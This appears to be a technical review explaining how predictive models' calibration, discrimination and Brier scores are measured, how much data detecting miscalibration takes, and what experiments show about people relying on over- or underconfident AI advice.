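# Can people judge how well calibrated a predictive model is, and what do they gain or lose by using a simpler one?

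## What do calibration, accuracy and simplicity mean?

A predictive model uses known facts about a case to estimate something not yet known, usually as a probability. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will fall ill again, and banks use them to estimate who will repay a loan. People act on these probabilities, and a doctor who reads "30%" will do something different from one who reads "3%". A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Many models are too large for anyone to follow, and some researchers would prefer smaller ones that people can read and check, even if they are somewhat less accurate. This section defines calibration, accuracy and simplicity separately because people tend to confuse them in everyday speech.

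Shao, Shu and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to 62,085 admissions at a large hospital in Shanghai to predict whether a patient would be back within 30 days of going home (*Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data*). The model has five inputs: age, length of stay, total bill, year of discharge and diagnostic group. It uses logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The base rate, meaning the overall share of patients who came back, was about 13%.

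### Calibration

A readmission model is calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it gives a probability p, a share p return. In symbols:

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

Here Y is 1 for a patient who returns and 0 for a patient who does not, and the vertical bar means "given that". Of the patients who score 20%, 20 in 100 should return. This is a claim about the group, so no single patient can refute it. If half of these patients are old and return at a rate of 30%, and the other half are young and return at a rate of 10%, the definition still holds, even though the score is too low for every old patient and too high for every young one. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe stricter and looser versions of the definition. The loosest requires only that the average prediction equal the base rate. The strictest, which they regard as utopian, requires the right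 probability for every combination of inputs. The definition above is between the two.

The definition also covers models that answer questions. For these models, the number is a confidence score, the probability a model gives that its own answer is right, and Y is 1 when the answer is right. (A readmission model that puts a patient's risk at 10%, and so predicts "will not return", has 90% confidence in that prediction.) An overconfident model's confidence is higher than the rate at which it is right, and an underconfident model's is lower. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, created a calibrated adviser and an overconfident one for an experiment. For the calibrated adviser, they drew a confidence at random between 50% and 95%, then made its answer correct with that probability. For the overconfident one, they displayed the confidence they had drawn but made the answer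 correct with a lower probability. Draws from that range average 72.5%. The calibrated adviser was right on 71% of problems and the overconfident one on 64%.

Analysts check a real model's calibration by comparing its past predictions with what happened. They sort the cases by predicted probability, divide them into groups (usually five or ten) and plot one point per group on a reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot. The horizontal axis shows the group's average predicted probability, and the vertical axis shows the share of its cases in which the event happened. The two figures agree for points on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that the event happened less often than the model predicted, and a point above it means that the event happened more often. If the points form a line flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right, the model's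 predictions are too extreme.

In Shanghai the points lay close to the diagonal, with a slight departure among the highest-risk patients. But Shao and colleagues drew the plot from the same admissions they had used to fit the model, which makes the test easier. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, checking an existing model for ovarian cancer on 894 new patients. The curve ran almost entirely above the diagonal, and there were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted.

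The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. In the form that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use, it is

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |confₖ − accₖ|

where nₖ is the number of cases in group k, N is the total, confₖ is the group's average stated confidence and accₖ is the share the model got right. Take 100 answers. The model gives 50 of them 90% confidence and gets 40 right, a gap of 0.10. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 60% and gets 30 right, which is no gap at all. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

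The formula takes absolute values, so the ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model had got all 50 of its 90% answers right, it would have been underconfident, and the ECE would still be 0.05. The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose the model gets 40 of the first 50 right and 35 of the second 50. The gaps are now 0.10 in opposite directions, and the ECE is 0.10. If an analyst put all 100 answers into a single group, the average confidence would be 75%, 75 answers would be right, and the ECE would be zero.

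### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Computing it for a model that gives probabilities requires choosing a cut-off. At a cut-off of 16.7%, the Shanghai model correctly identifies 64% of the patients who return and 79% of those who do not, so its accuracy is roughly 77%. A rule that predicts "will not return" for every patient is 87% accurate. When an outcome is rare, a rule that never predicts it can therefore be more accurate than a model that identifies most cases.

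Discrimination is how well a model's scores separate cases with one outcome from cases with the other. The standard measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Shanghai model's AUC is 0.743, so it orders about three in four such pairs correctly. That is above the usual range for readmission models, which *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* puts at 0.60 to 0.70, whatever the algorithm.

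A model can be perfect at either discrimination or calibration and fail at the other. A forecaster who gives every patient a 13% chance of returning is perfectly calibrated if 13% of them return, but the forecasts don't help a nurse decide whom to telephone, and the AUC is 0.5. A model that gives 2% to every patient who will return and 1% to everyone else has an AUC of 1, but its probabilities are badly wrong. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, any transformation that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues note that if all their cancer model's probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would stay the same, but doctors would advise even women at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

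Less extreme versions of this happen in practice. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two models of heart disease risk on two million British patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 in every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206, almost twice as many. Ranking is enough when a hospital has nurses for 50 follow-up calls a week and only needs to choose which patients to ring, but not when a decision depends on the size of the risk.

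### The Brier score

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a model gives a patient a 30% chance of returning, the squared difference is 0.49 if she returns and 0.09 if she does not.

To see what goes into the score, take group k, a share wₖ of all cases, with stated probability pₖ and observed rate qₖ. Its average squared error is qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ². *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra: the expression multiplies out to pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ, and adding and subtracting qₖ² turns that into (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ). The first part is the group's calibration error. Averaged over all groups, the second part equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the base rate. So

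Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The three terms are miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed rates spread out around the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no model can change it. For the 100 answers above, of which 70 were right, miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205.

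With a base rate of 13%, uncertainty is 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.113. Three imaginary forecasters show how the other terms behave:

| Forecaster | AUC | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone 13% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.113 |
| Gives 2% to those who return, 1% to the rest | 1 | 0.125 | 0.113 | 0.125 |
| Gives 0% to those who return, 100% to the rest | 0 | 1 | 0.113 | 1 |

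The perfect ranker scores worse than the forecaster who knows only the base rate. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution ignores direction, so a forecaster who is always wrong has the maximum possible resolution (last row).

The table also helps readers interpret the Shanghai model's Brier score of 0.098, which Shao and colleagues call good. The fair comparison is with 0.113, the score for giving every patient the base rate. The model removes about 13% of that error. Its score is low mostly because few patients come back.

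Optimizing a model only for calibration can make it much less accurate. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers that earlier researchers had recommended because it gave the lowest calibration error. The method sorts the scores for each class into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the frequency observed there. On a set of images with 100 classes, averaged over seven models, it cut the miscalibration term from 0.039 to 0.003 (both multiplied by 100), but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoother recalibration method reduced miscalibration by less and left accuracy and discrimination almost unchanged.

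### Four things people call simplicity

A model may be simple because it uses few inputs, because a person can compute it by hand, because people can see how it works, or because it has low capacity, meaning a limited ability to fit different patterns in data. These properties often occur together, but a model can have one without the others.

The LACE index, a readmission score that hospitals use, has all four properties. It adds points for length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits, and a nurse can do the sum on paper. The Shanghai model has few inputs, readable weights and low capacity, but one input sorts patients into 68 diagnostic categories and the last step needs an exponential, so it is impractical to calculate by hand at the bedside. A nearest-neighbour model finds the past patients most like the new one and reports how many of them returned.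 *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts that method as transparent because every step can be inspected, even though it has no compact formula and needs the records of all past patients. Additive models, which sum one curve per input, are also readable but often too large to compute by hand.

Here, "simple" describes a model with few inputs that a person can compute from a single page, and "transparent" describes one whose workings the user can see and read. A black-box model hides its workings or is too large to follow.

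Researchers use "simple" to mean different things. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight inputs and either displayed or hid its weights. The predictions stayed the same, so the study did not test the effect of capacity, meaning how flexibly a model can fit data. Van Calster and colleagues are concerned with capacity when they recommend simpler models for small datasets, because a flexible model fitted to few patients picks up noise and makes predictions that are too extreme. They suggest using fewer inputs or a less flexible algorithm, but warn that a model can also be too simple. A finding about visible weights therefore doesn't support a claim about capacity, or vice versa.

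### Measuring what people do with a model

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measure it by showing someone a case, asking them to guess the model's prediction, and calculating how far the guess is from the actual prediction.

Trust is easily confused with reliance. Trust is a belief, which experimenters mostly measure by asking people about it. After each of 30 problems, Srinivasan and Thomason had people rate from 0 to 10 how far they trusted the AI to help them. Reliance is acting on the model's advice. Its crudest measure is the share of final decisions that agree with the model, which also counts people who would have decided the same way unaided. So most experimenters ask for a decision first, then show the advice and let people change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found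 this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It lets experimenters calculate the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. A nurse who starts at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

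None of this shows whether the person was right to switch. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Suppose a nurse and a model disagree about 40 patients, and the model is right about 25 of them. The nurse switches to the model's answer in 20 of those 25 cases and in 6 of the 15 where the model is wrong. The switch fraction is 26 in 40, or 65%, under-reliance is 5 in 25, or 20%, and over-reliance is 6 in 15, or 40%. Both rates are necessary, because someone who always follows the model has no under-reliance even if the model is often wrong.

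Studies define over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts it as over-reliance when a person starts out wrong, receives the same wrong answer from the model and stays wrong. A newer convention excludes this case because the advice didn't change the person's answer. The same behaviour can therefore produce two different over-reliance rates.

Trust affects how much people rely on a model, but the two are only loosely linked. The doctors whom Srinivasan and Thomason tested accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, people's answers to a questionnaire on trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed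 the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, but their own predictions were just as far from the visible model's as from the hidden model's.

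## How much evidence does it take to know that a model is calibrated?

A person can judge a model's calibration only by comparing many predictions with what happened. A fair standard for that person is an ideal statistician who has the same cases, remembers all of them and makes no arithmetic errors. If the statistician could not detect an overconfident model from 30 cases, it makes little sense to fault a nurse for missing it from the same cases.

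### Counting cases

Suppose a model gives a set of answers 80% confidence but gets only 70% of them right. The statistician tests the claim of 80% under the usual conventions: a 5% chance of a false alarm if the claim is true, counting errors in either direction, and an 80% chance of detection if the real rate is 70%. The number of answers with known outcomes that this takes is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 137

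The square roots measure how much single outcomes vary under the two rates. The multipliers come from the normal curve, 1.96 for the 5% and 0.84 for the 80%.

Suppose a model gives 30 answers, each with 80% confidence. It will get 24 right on average if it is calibrated and 21 if its true accuracy is 70%, but chance alone typically moves the count by about two. To keep false alarms near 5%, the statistician can call the model miscalibrated only if it gets 19 or fewer right, and a model with 70% accuracy does so only 27% of the time. Smaller errors take far more answers to detect, because halving the gap between confidence and accuracy roughly quadruples the number needed. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 75% takes 528 answers, and distinguishing 80% from 78% takes about 3,200.

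The 137 answers must all have scores near 80%. If one answer in ten has such a score, the user must go through 1,370 answers to find 137, which takes 274 working days at five answers a day.

If the statistician checks ten score bands with a 5% false alarm rate in each, a perfectly calibrated model fails in at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Cutting the rate to 0.5% per band raises the number of answers needed near 80% from 137 to 228, or about 2,300 for ten bands of that size. If a band holds only 2% of the answers, getting 228 in it takes more than 11,000 answers overall. A tighter tolerance doesn't help. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) observes that even a forecaster who truthfully reports the real probabilities can fail a finite calibration test if the permitted error is small enough.

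### Why a measured ECE can mislead

Most published evaluations report one number, the ECE, which small samples tend to inflate. A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of zero, but if it is tested on 300 answers, with scores spread evenly from 50% to 100% and divided into ten groups of 30, its measured ECE will be about 0.06. This happens because the share of right answers in each group differs by chance from the average confidence, usually by a few points, and the formula takes absolute values, so differences above and below don't cancel. The measured ECE will be about 0.10 with 30 groups of ten answers, and just under 0.02 with 3,000 answers in ten groups. An ECE of 0.06 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of cases and groups used to calculate it.

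Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets real errors in opposite directions cancel. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an extreme example. A model predicts 49.9% for half of all cases, which all turn out "no", and 50.1% for the other half, which all turn out "yes". With an even number of equal bins, such as ten, a boundary at 50% separates the two halves and the ECE is 0.499. With an odd number, such as eleven, both halves land in the middle bin and the ECE is zero.

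No method of estimating the ECE removes the problem altogether. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the limit for the squared ECE. If a model can give any score in some range around c, then for every estimation method there is some population on which its average estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125, however large the sample. This is because a model with continuous scores almost never gives the same score twice, so the data can't show how often events with a score of exactly 0.7312 happen unless the analyst assumes that cases with similar scores behave alike.

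*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ECE is testable without such assumptions only for models that give a limited number of distinct scores. This gives simple models an advantage unrelated to readability. A points score such as the LACE index has few possible totals, so many patients share each one, and an analyst can compare the risk predicted for each total with the observed outcome rate without choosing bins.

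### Newer measures

A user would want a calibration measure to be testable and actionable, the two properties in that paper's title. A measure is testable if we can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable if a small value guarantees that people who act on the scores lose little. The ECE is actionable but in general not testable.

An alternative measure, distance from calibration, is the smallest average change to the scores that would make the model calibrated. It treats the model with scores of 49.9% and 50.1% as nearly calibrated, because moving every score by 0.1 percentage points would calibrate it. But Rossellini and colleagues show that such a model can lead to bad decisions. Suppose three quarters of cases score 74.9% and turn out "yes", while the rest score 75.1% and turn out "no". Anyone who acts at 75% and above is wrong every time. The sample needed to estimate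 the distance depends on which version is used. For a relaxed version, *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) shows that a sample on the order of 1/ε² is enough to detect a distance of ε. For the strict version, *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that the sample must grow with the square root of the number of distinct inputs, though far fewer cases are enough to avoid overestimating the distance.

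Rossellini and colleagues propose the Cutoff Calibration Error instead. For each range of scores, the analyst adds up outcome minus score over the cases in that range and divides by the total number of cases in the sample. The error is the largest absolute value over all ranges. Someone who acts when the score is above a fixed threshold loses at most twice this error compared with the best rule under which higher scores never make action less likely. The guarantee for their estimate holds for every model and population, but estimating the error to within 0.05 with 95% certainty takes about 200,000 cases by their formula, whose constants are surely pessimistic.

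Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object to the restriction on rules. Rossellini and colleagues had set aside rules that switch back and forth between acting and not acting, on the ground that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. But suppose a model's scores are alternately too high and too low across many narrow ranges. The errors largely cancel over any wider range, so the Cutoff error stays small, but the best response may switch many times. Rossellini and colleagues are probably right about everyday users, but Bairaktari and colleagues have a point that one can't know in advance what kind of error a model makes. Their own measure rounds the scores first, and its sampling error falls almost as fast as 1/√n. With a binned ECE the best known rate is n to the power −1/3, so halving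 the error takes eight times the data instead of about four. They also prove that no measure can both protect people who take every decimal of a score at face value (71.3% rather than "about 70%") and tend to zero on samples from a calibrated model.

Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins by sorting the cases by score and multiplying each case's error (outcome minus score) by its neighbour's. If the model is calibrated, these products average zero. If it is overconfident at some level, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign and the average is positive. Their test controls false alarms at any sample size, whatever the model, but it too needs a large sample to detect miscalibration. For a model whose scores are all close to 80% and whose real rate is 70%, the average product reaches the alarm level only at about 4,300 cases, compared with 137 for a test designed to detect that specific error.

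### Errors that an average hides

More data does not reveal errors that cancel out when a check averages over different groups. If an event happens 90% of the time in one half of a population and 50% of the time in the other, a model that gives everyone 70% is perfectly calibrated overall and will satisfy all these measures even with a million cases. Its predictions are still too low for one half and too high for the other, as the readmission score was for old and young patients.

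By the formula that gave 137, an analyst who knows which groups to compare needs only 34 cases from the first group or 44 from the second to find the error. Knowing which groups matter is harder. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, and 137 cases in each would come to about 140,000 for a single score band. Small groups are also the easiest to overlook. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated for the general population but not for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure.

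Calibration by subgroup requires scores to match frequencies within each group separately. Its general form, multicalibration, requires this for a whole collection of groups, which may overlap. Someone has to choose the collection, and Gopalan and Hu note that the available data and computing power limit the choice. No choice of groups lets calibration verify an individual prediction. Two calibrated forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

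Real models can have a milder form of the same defect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that on some datasets, an AI's confidence matched its accuracy on average but was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

### Passing the test without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, mentions one who always gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast. That forecaster has to know the frequency, but a later result shows that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that.

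Each day, a forecaster announces a probability of rain and then learns whether it rained. The forecaster passes the calibration test if, for every p, the share of rainy days among those with a forecast near p approaches p in the long run. Dawid proved that someone who announces the true probabilities will eventually pass. Oakes (1985) showed that no fixed rule passes against every possible sequence of weather. An opponent who controls the weather and knows the rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so that it rains on every day with a forecast of 30%.

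Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can win this game by drawing forecasts at random in a way that brings stated probabilities and observed frequencies arbitrarily close together, whatever the weather does. This works even if the opponent knows the method, as long as they don't know the day's draw.

Sergiu Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) gives the shortest argument. The forecaster predicts rain over a long but finite number of days, using only multiples of, say, 5%. This makes a finite game in which the opponent chooses the weather to maximise the calibration error and the forecaster tries to minimise it. If the opponent has to reveal a plan for the weather first, which may itself involve chance, the forecaster can work out each day's probability of rain under that plan and announce the rounded figure. Over many days the error will be small.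 Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order of moves does not matter in such a game if both sides may randomise, so the forecaster can do as well without seeing the plan. A random strategy therefore exists that keeps the error small against every plan, though the argument does not show how to construct it.

*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) uses a more hands-on idea. Suppose it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 40% and too seldom on days with a forecast of 45%. The forecaster picks between the two at random. Rain makes the record worse if the forecast was 40% and better if it was 45%, and a dry day does the opposite. The forecaster chooses the odds so that these effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains. This limits the errors in the record without the forecaster learning anything about the weather.

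The trick depends on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast, so a model that developers freeze and then check on new patients can't use it. The trick also doesn't make forecasts useful. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) point out in *A nonmanipulable test* that the forecasts may stay far from the true probabilities forever. But if a client announces a calibration test in advance, an ignorant forecaster can be almost sure of passing, so the client learns nothing about the forecaster's expertise from the result.

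Later researchers found that many other tests have the same weakness, including every test that uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test without this weakness, which requires the expert to state a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible history, including those that never occur. Another remedy is to compare experts. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a test that groups outcomes by the combination of forecasts, so the days when one expert says 40% are divided according to the other's forecast. A charlatan who is compared with an informed expert passes this test only under a very restricted set of circumstances. For ordinary use, the resolution term of the Brier score is enough to identify anyone who forecasts the base rate every day.

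### What calibration guarantees, and to whom

Calibration is still worth having because people who know nothing about a case except its calibrated score can do no better than to treat the score as the true probability. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and being without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it, so carrying it is better once p exceeds 10%. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%. The average loss on those days is 0.08 with the umbrella and 0.18 without it, exactly as the forecast implies. The same reasoning proves the result for every score and every decision. Conversely, if taking the scores at face value is best for every possible decision, the model is calibrated. When calibration is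 only approximate, trusting the scores adds at most twice the true ECE to the average loss, if losses range from 0 to 1.

Experts who use models usually have more to go on than the score. Jessica Hullman, writing on Columbia University's *Statistical Modeling* blog, remarks that if doctors had nothing to add, hospitals could automate the decision. Doctors talk to patients and notice things that are never entered into the model. They may also have to defend each decision individually, and an average over many patients does not help them do that.

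Extra information can do more than make the score incomplete. It can reverse its meaning. Imagine a model that estimates the chance of appendicitis from temperature and blood tests, and a doctor who also examines the patient. Operating is worthwhile if the chance is above 65%. Some patients have taken drugs that hide a fever, which lowers their score, and the examination picks up that they are ill. Suppose the four combinations below are equally common:

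| Share with appendicitis | Score of 40% | Score of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor not worried | 10% | 60% |
| Doctor worried | 70% | 60% |
| All patients | 40% | 60% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's worry is also informative: 65% of the patients who worry her have appendicitis, against 35% of the others. But the right policy is to operate only when she is worried and the score is low. No sensible doctor would choose this policy, because it means operating when the score is 40% and declining when it is 60%. If she operates on everyone who worries her, she gains as much on those with low scores, 70% of whom have appendicitis, as she loses on those with high scores, 60% of whom have it, so she does no better than if she never operated.

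Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many such situations, in which the scores are perfectly calibrated but every policy of acting more readily at higher confidence falls short of the best one. They propose a property called alignment, which requires that the actual rate never fall when the model's confidence or the person's own confidence rises. Multicalibration achieves this if the groups are the person's levels of confidence. In the example, the model would take the doctor's worry as an input and give 70% instead of 40% to the feverless patients who worry her, and 10% to the patients with low scores who don't. This requires her to record her own view before she sees the score, and each level of her confidence needs its own calibration data.

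The evidence for the repair is weaker than the theory behind it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez re-analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone on only one task, recognising cities from photographs, which also had the best alignment. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and some of the rates used in the comparison were calculated from as few as 30 predictions. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a later experiment by the same researchers, in which realigning the scores brought people's final guesses only about two percentage points closer to the best ones.

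Alignment also affects how much experience a person needs to learn when to follow a score. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures this by regret, the total payoff a learner loses over T cases compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let H be the number of levels of the person's confidence and B the number of different scores. Without alignment, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), even for a perfect learner who sees every outcome. With perfect alignment, a learner can keep it to about √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of scores. For example, a doctor who has three levels of confidence and uses a model with ten possible scores would have to learn 30 combinations one by one without alignment, but only three cut-offs with it, one for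 each level of her confidence.

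## Can people tell when a model's confidence scores are wrong?

People who never learn whether a model was right tend to assume that its confidence scores are accurate. With outcome feedback, which tells them after each case whether the model was right, most people work out within about 50 cases which scores to act on. Checking calibration is harder. Even an ideal statistician needs 137 outcomes to notice that answers with 80% confidence are right only 70% of the time, and nobody in the experiments below saw that many.

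### Scores that people cannot check

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person chose a city, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then switch. The AI was right on 70% of the photographs in all three groups, but its confidence scores averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Individual scores fell within 15 points of the group's average. After ten practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and then classified 30 more.

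Only 12 of the 42 people (28.6%) with the underconfident AI recognised it as underconfident, and 11 of the 42 (26.2%) with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. Choosing at random among the three options would have given 33%. Most people in both groups thought the scores were about right, and they trusted the AI about as much as people whose AI was calibrated.

The experiment gave no outcome feedback at any stage, so participants could compare the AI's answers only with their own guesses. Unaided people get about 65% of these photographs right, and participants rated their familiarity with the three cities at little more than 2 out of 5. Even an ideal statistician would have had almost no evidence for judging whether the scores were well calibrated. The result shows what people assume about a score when they can't check it, but not whether they would notice a wrong one if they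 could.

A second experiment, with another 126 people, added help during the practice round. Participants read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, learned after each photograph whether their final answer was right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end. With this help, 76.2% recognised underconfidence and 73.8% recognised overconfidence. The improvement must have come mostly from the statement, because ten outcomes are weak evidence of calibration. The AI got seven of the ten right, and a calibrated AI with scores of 80% would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time.

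Recognising the problem did not lead to better decisions on the 30 photographs that followed:

| Average score | Told about calibration | Switched to the AI's answer | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
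| 70% | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

(The under-reliance figures seem to include photographs on which people had already chosen the right city and had no reason to switch, so only the differences between groups mean much.)

Without the statement, people with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong answers, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more right ones. Both groups lost about 40% of the benefit of having an AI. With the statement, people followed the overconfident AI less readily, but they rejected its right answers along with its wrong ones, and their accuracy barely changed. People with the underconfident AI hardly changed their behaviour.

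The wording may explain part of this. The statement about overconfidence described an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Anyone who took 20 points off a score of 80% would have concluded that the AI was slightly worse than they were. But the statement about underconfidence exaggerated equally in the other direction, so its readers should have followed the AI much more. They didn't, and they trusted its predictions less than people did in the first experiment (4.4 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale). Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, and take a lack of confidence for a lack of skill.

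### How strongly a label moves people

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reports a much larger effect of calibration but uses the word differently. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, and people in a pilot study were right on about a quarter. Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with "calibrated" confidence and by 2 points on puzzles with "miscalibrated" confidence.

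Fregosi and colleagues counted a puzzle as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (eight puzzles), and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (seven). The other five had medium confidence. This classification is closer to a measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration can only be measured over many answers, and it requires probabilities rather than labels like "high". A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in five of the answers to which it gives 80%, and each of those errors could count as miscalibration under this definition.

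Everyone used the same AI, whose high and low confidence labels were right 8 times out of 15, so nobody in the study used a model with good scores. The 20-point and 2-point differences are between puzzles where the label happened to help and puzzles where it misled. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

The experiment does measure how much a label affects people. The researchers report odds, converted here to percentages. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it 32% of the time if the label was "high" and 12% if it was "low". When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it 35% of the time if the label was "high" and 86% if it was "low".

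Participants rated the AI's help as slightly more useful on the calibrated puzzles (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), and the researchers wonder whether people sensed the mismatches on the others. They may have, but ratings differed five times as much between high and low confidence labels (2.48 against 1.87), so the AI's stated confidence mattered more than its calibration.

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes people's self-confidence moving towards the AI's. This helps overconfident people when the AI is less confident than they are, but makes their overconfidence worse when the AI is more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that the AI's certainty had a clear but small effect on people's confidence in their own decisions, which was about 5.9 on a seven-point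 scale when the AI was certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was not.

### Learning from outcomes

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave people the feedback that the first photograph experiment lacked. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only clue. The AI was right half the time.

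| Condition | Best rule | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

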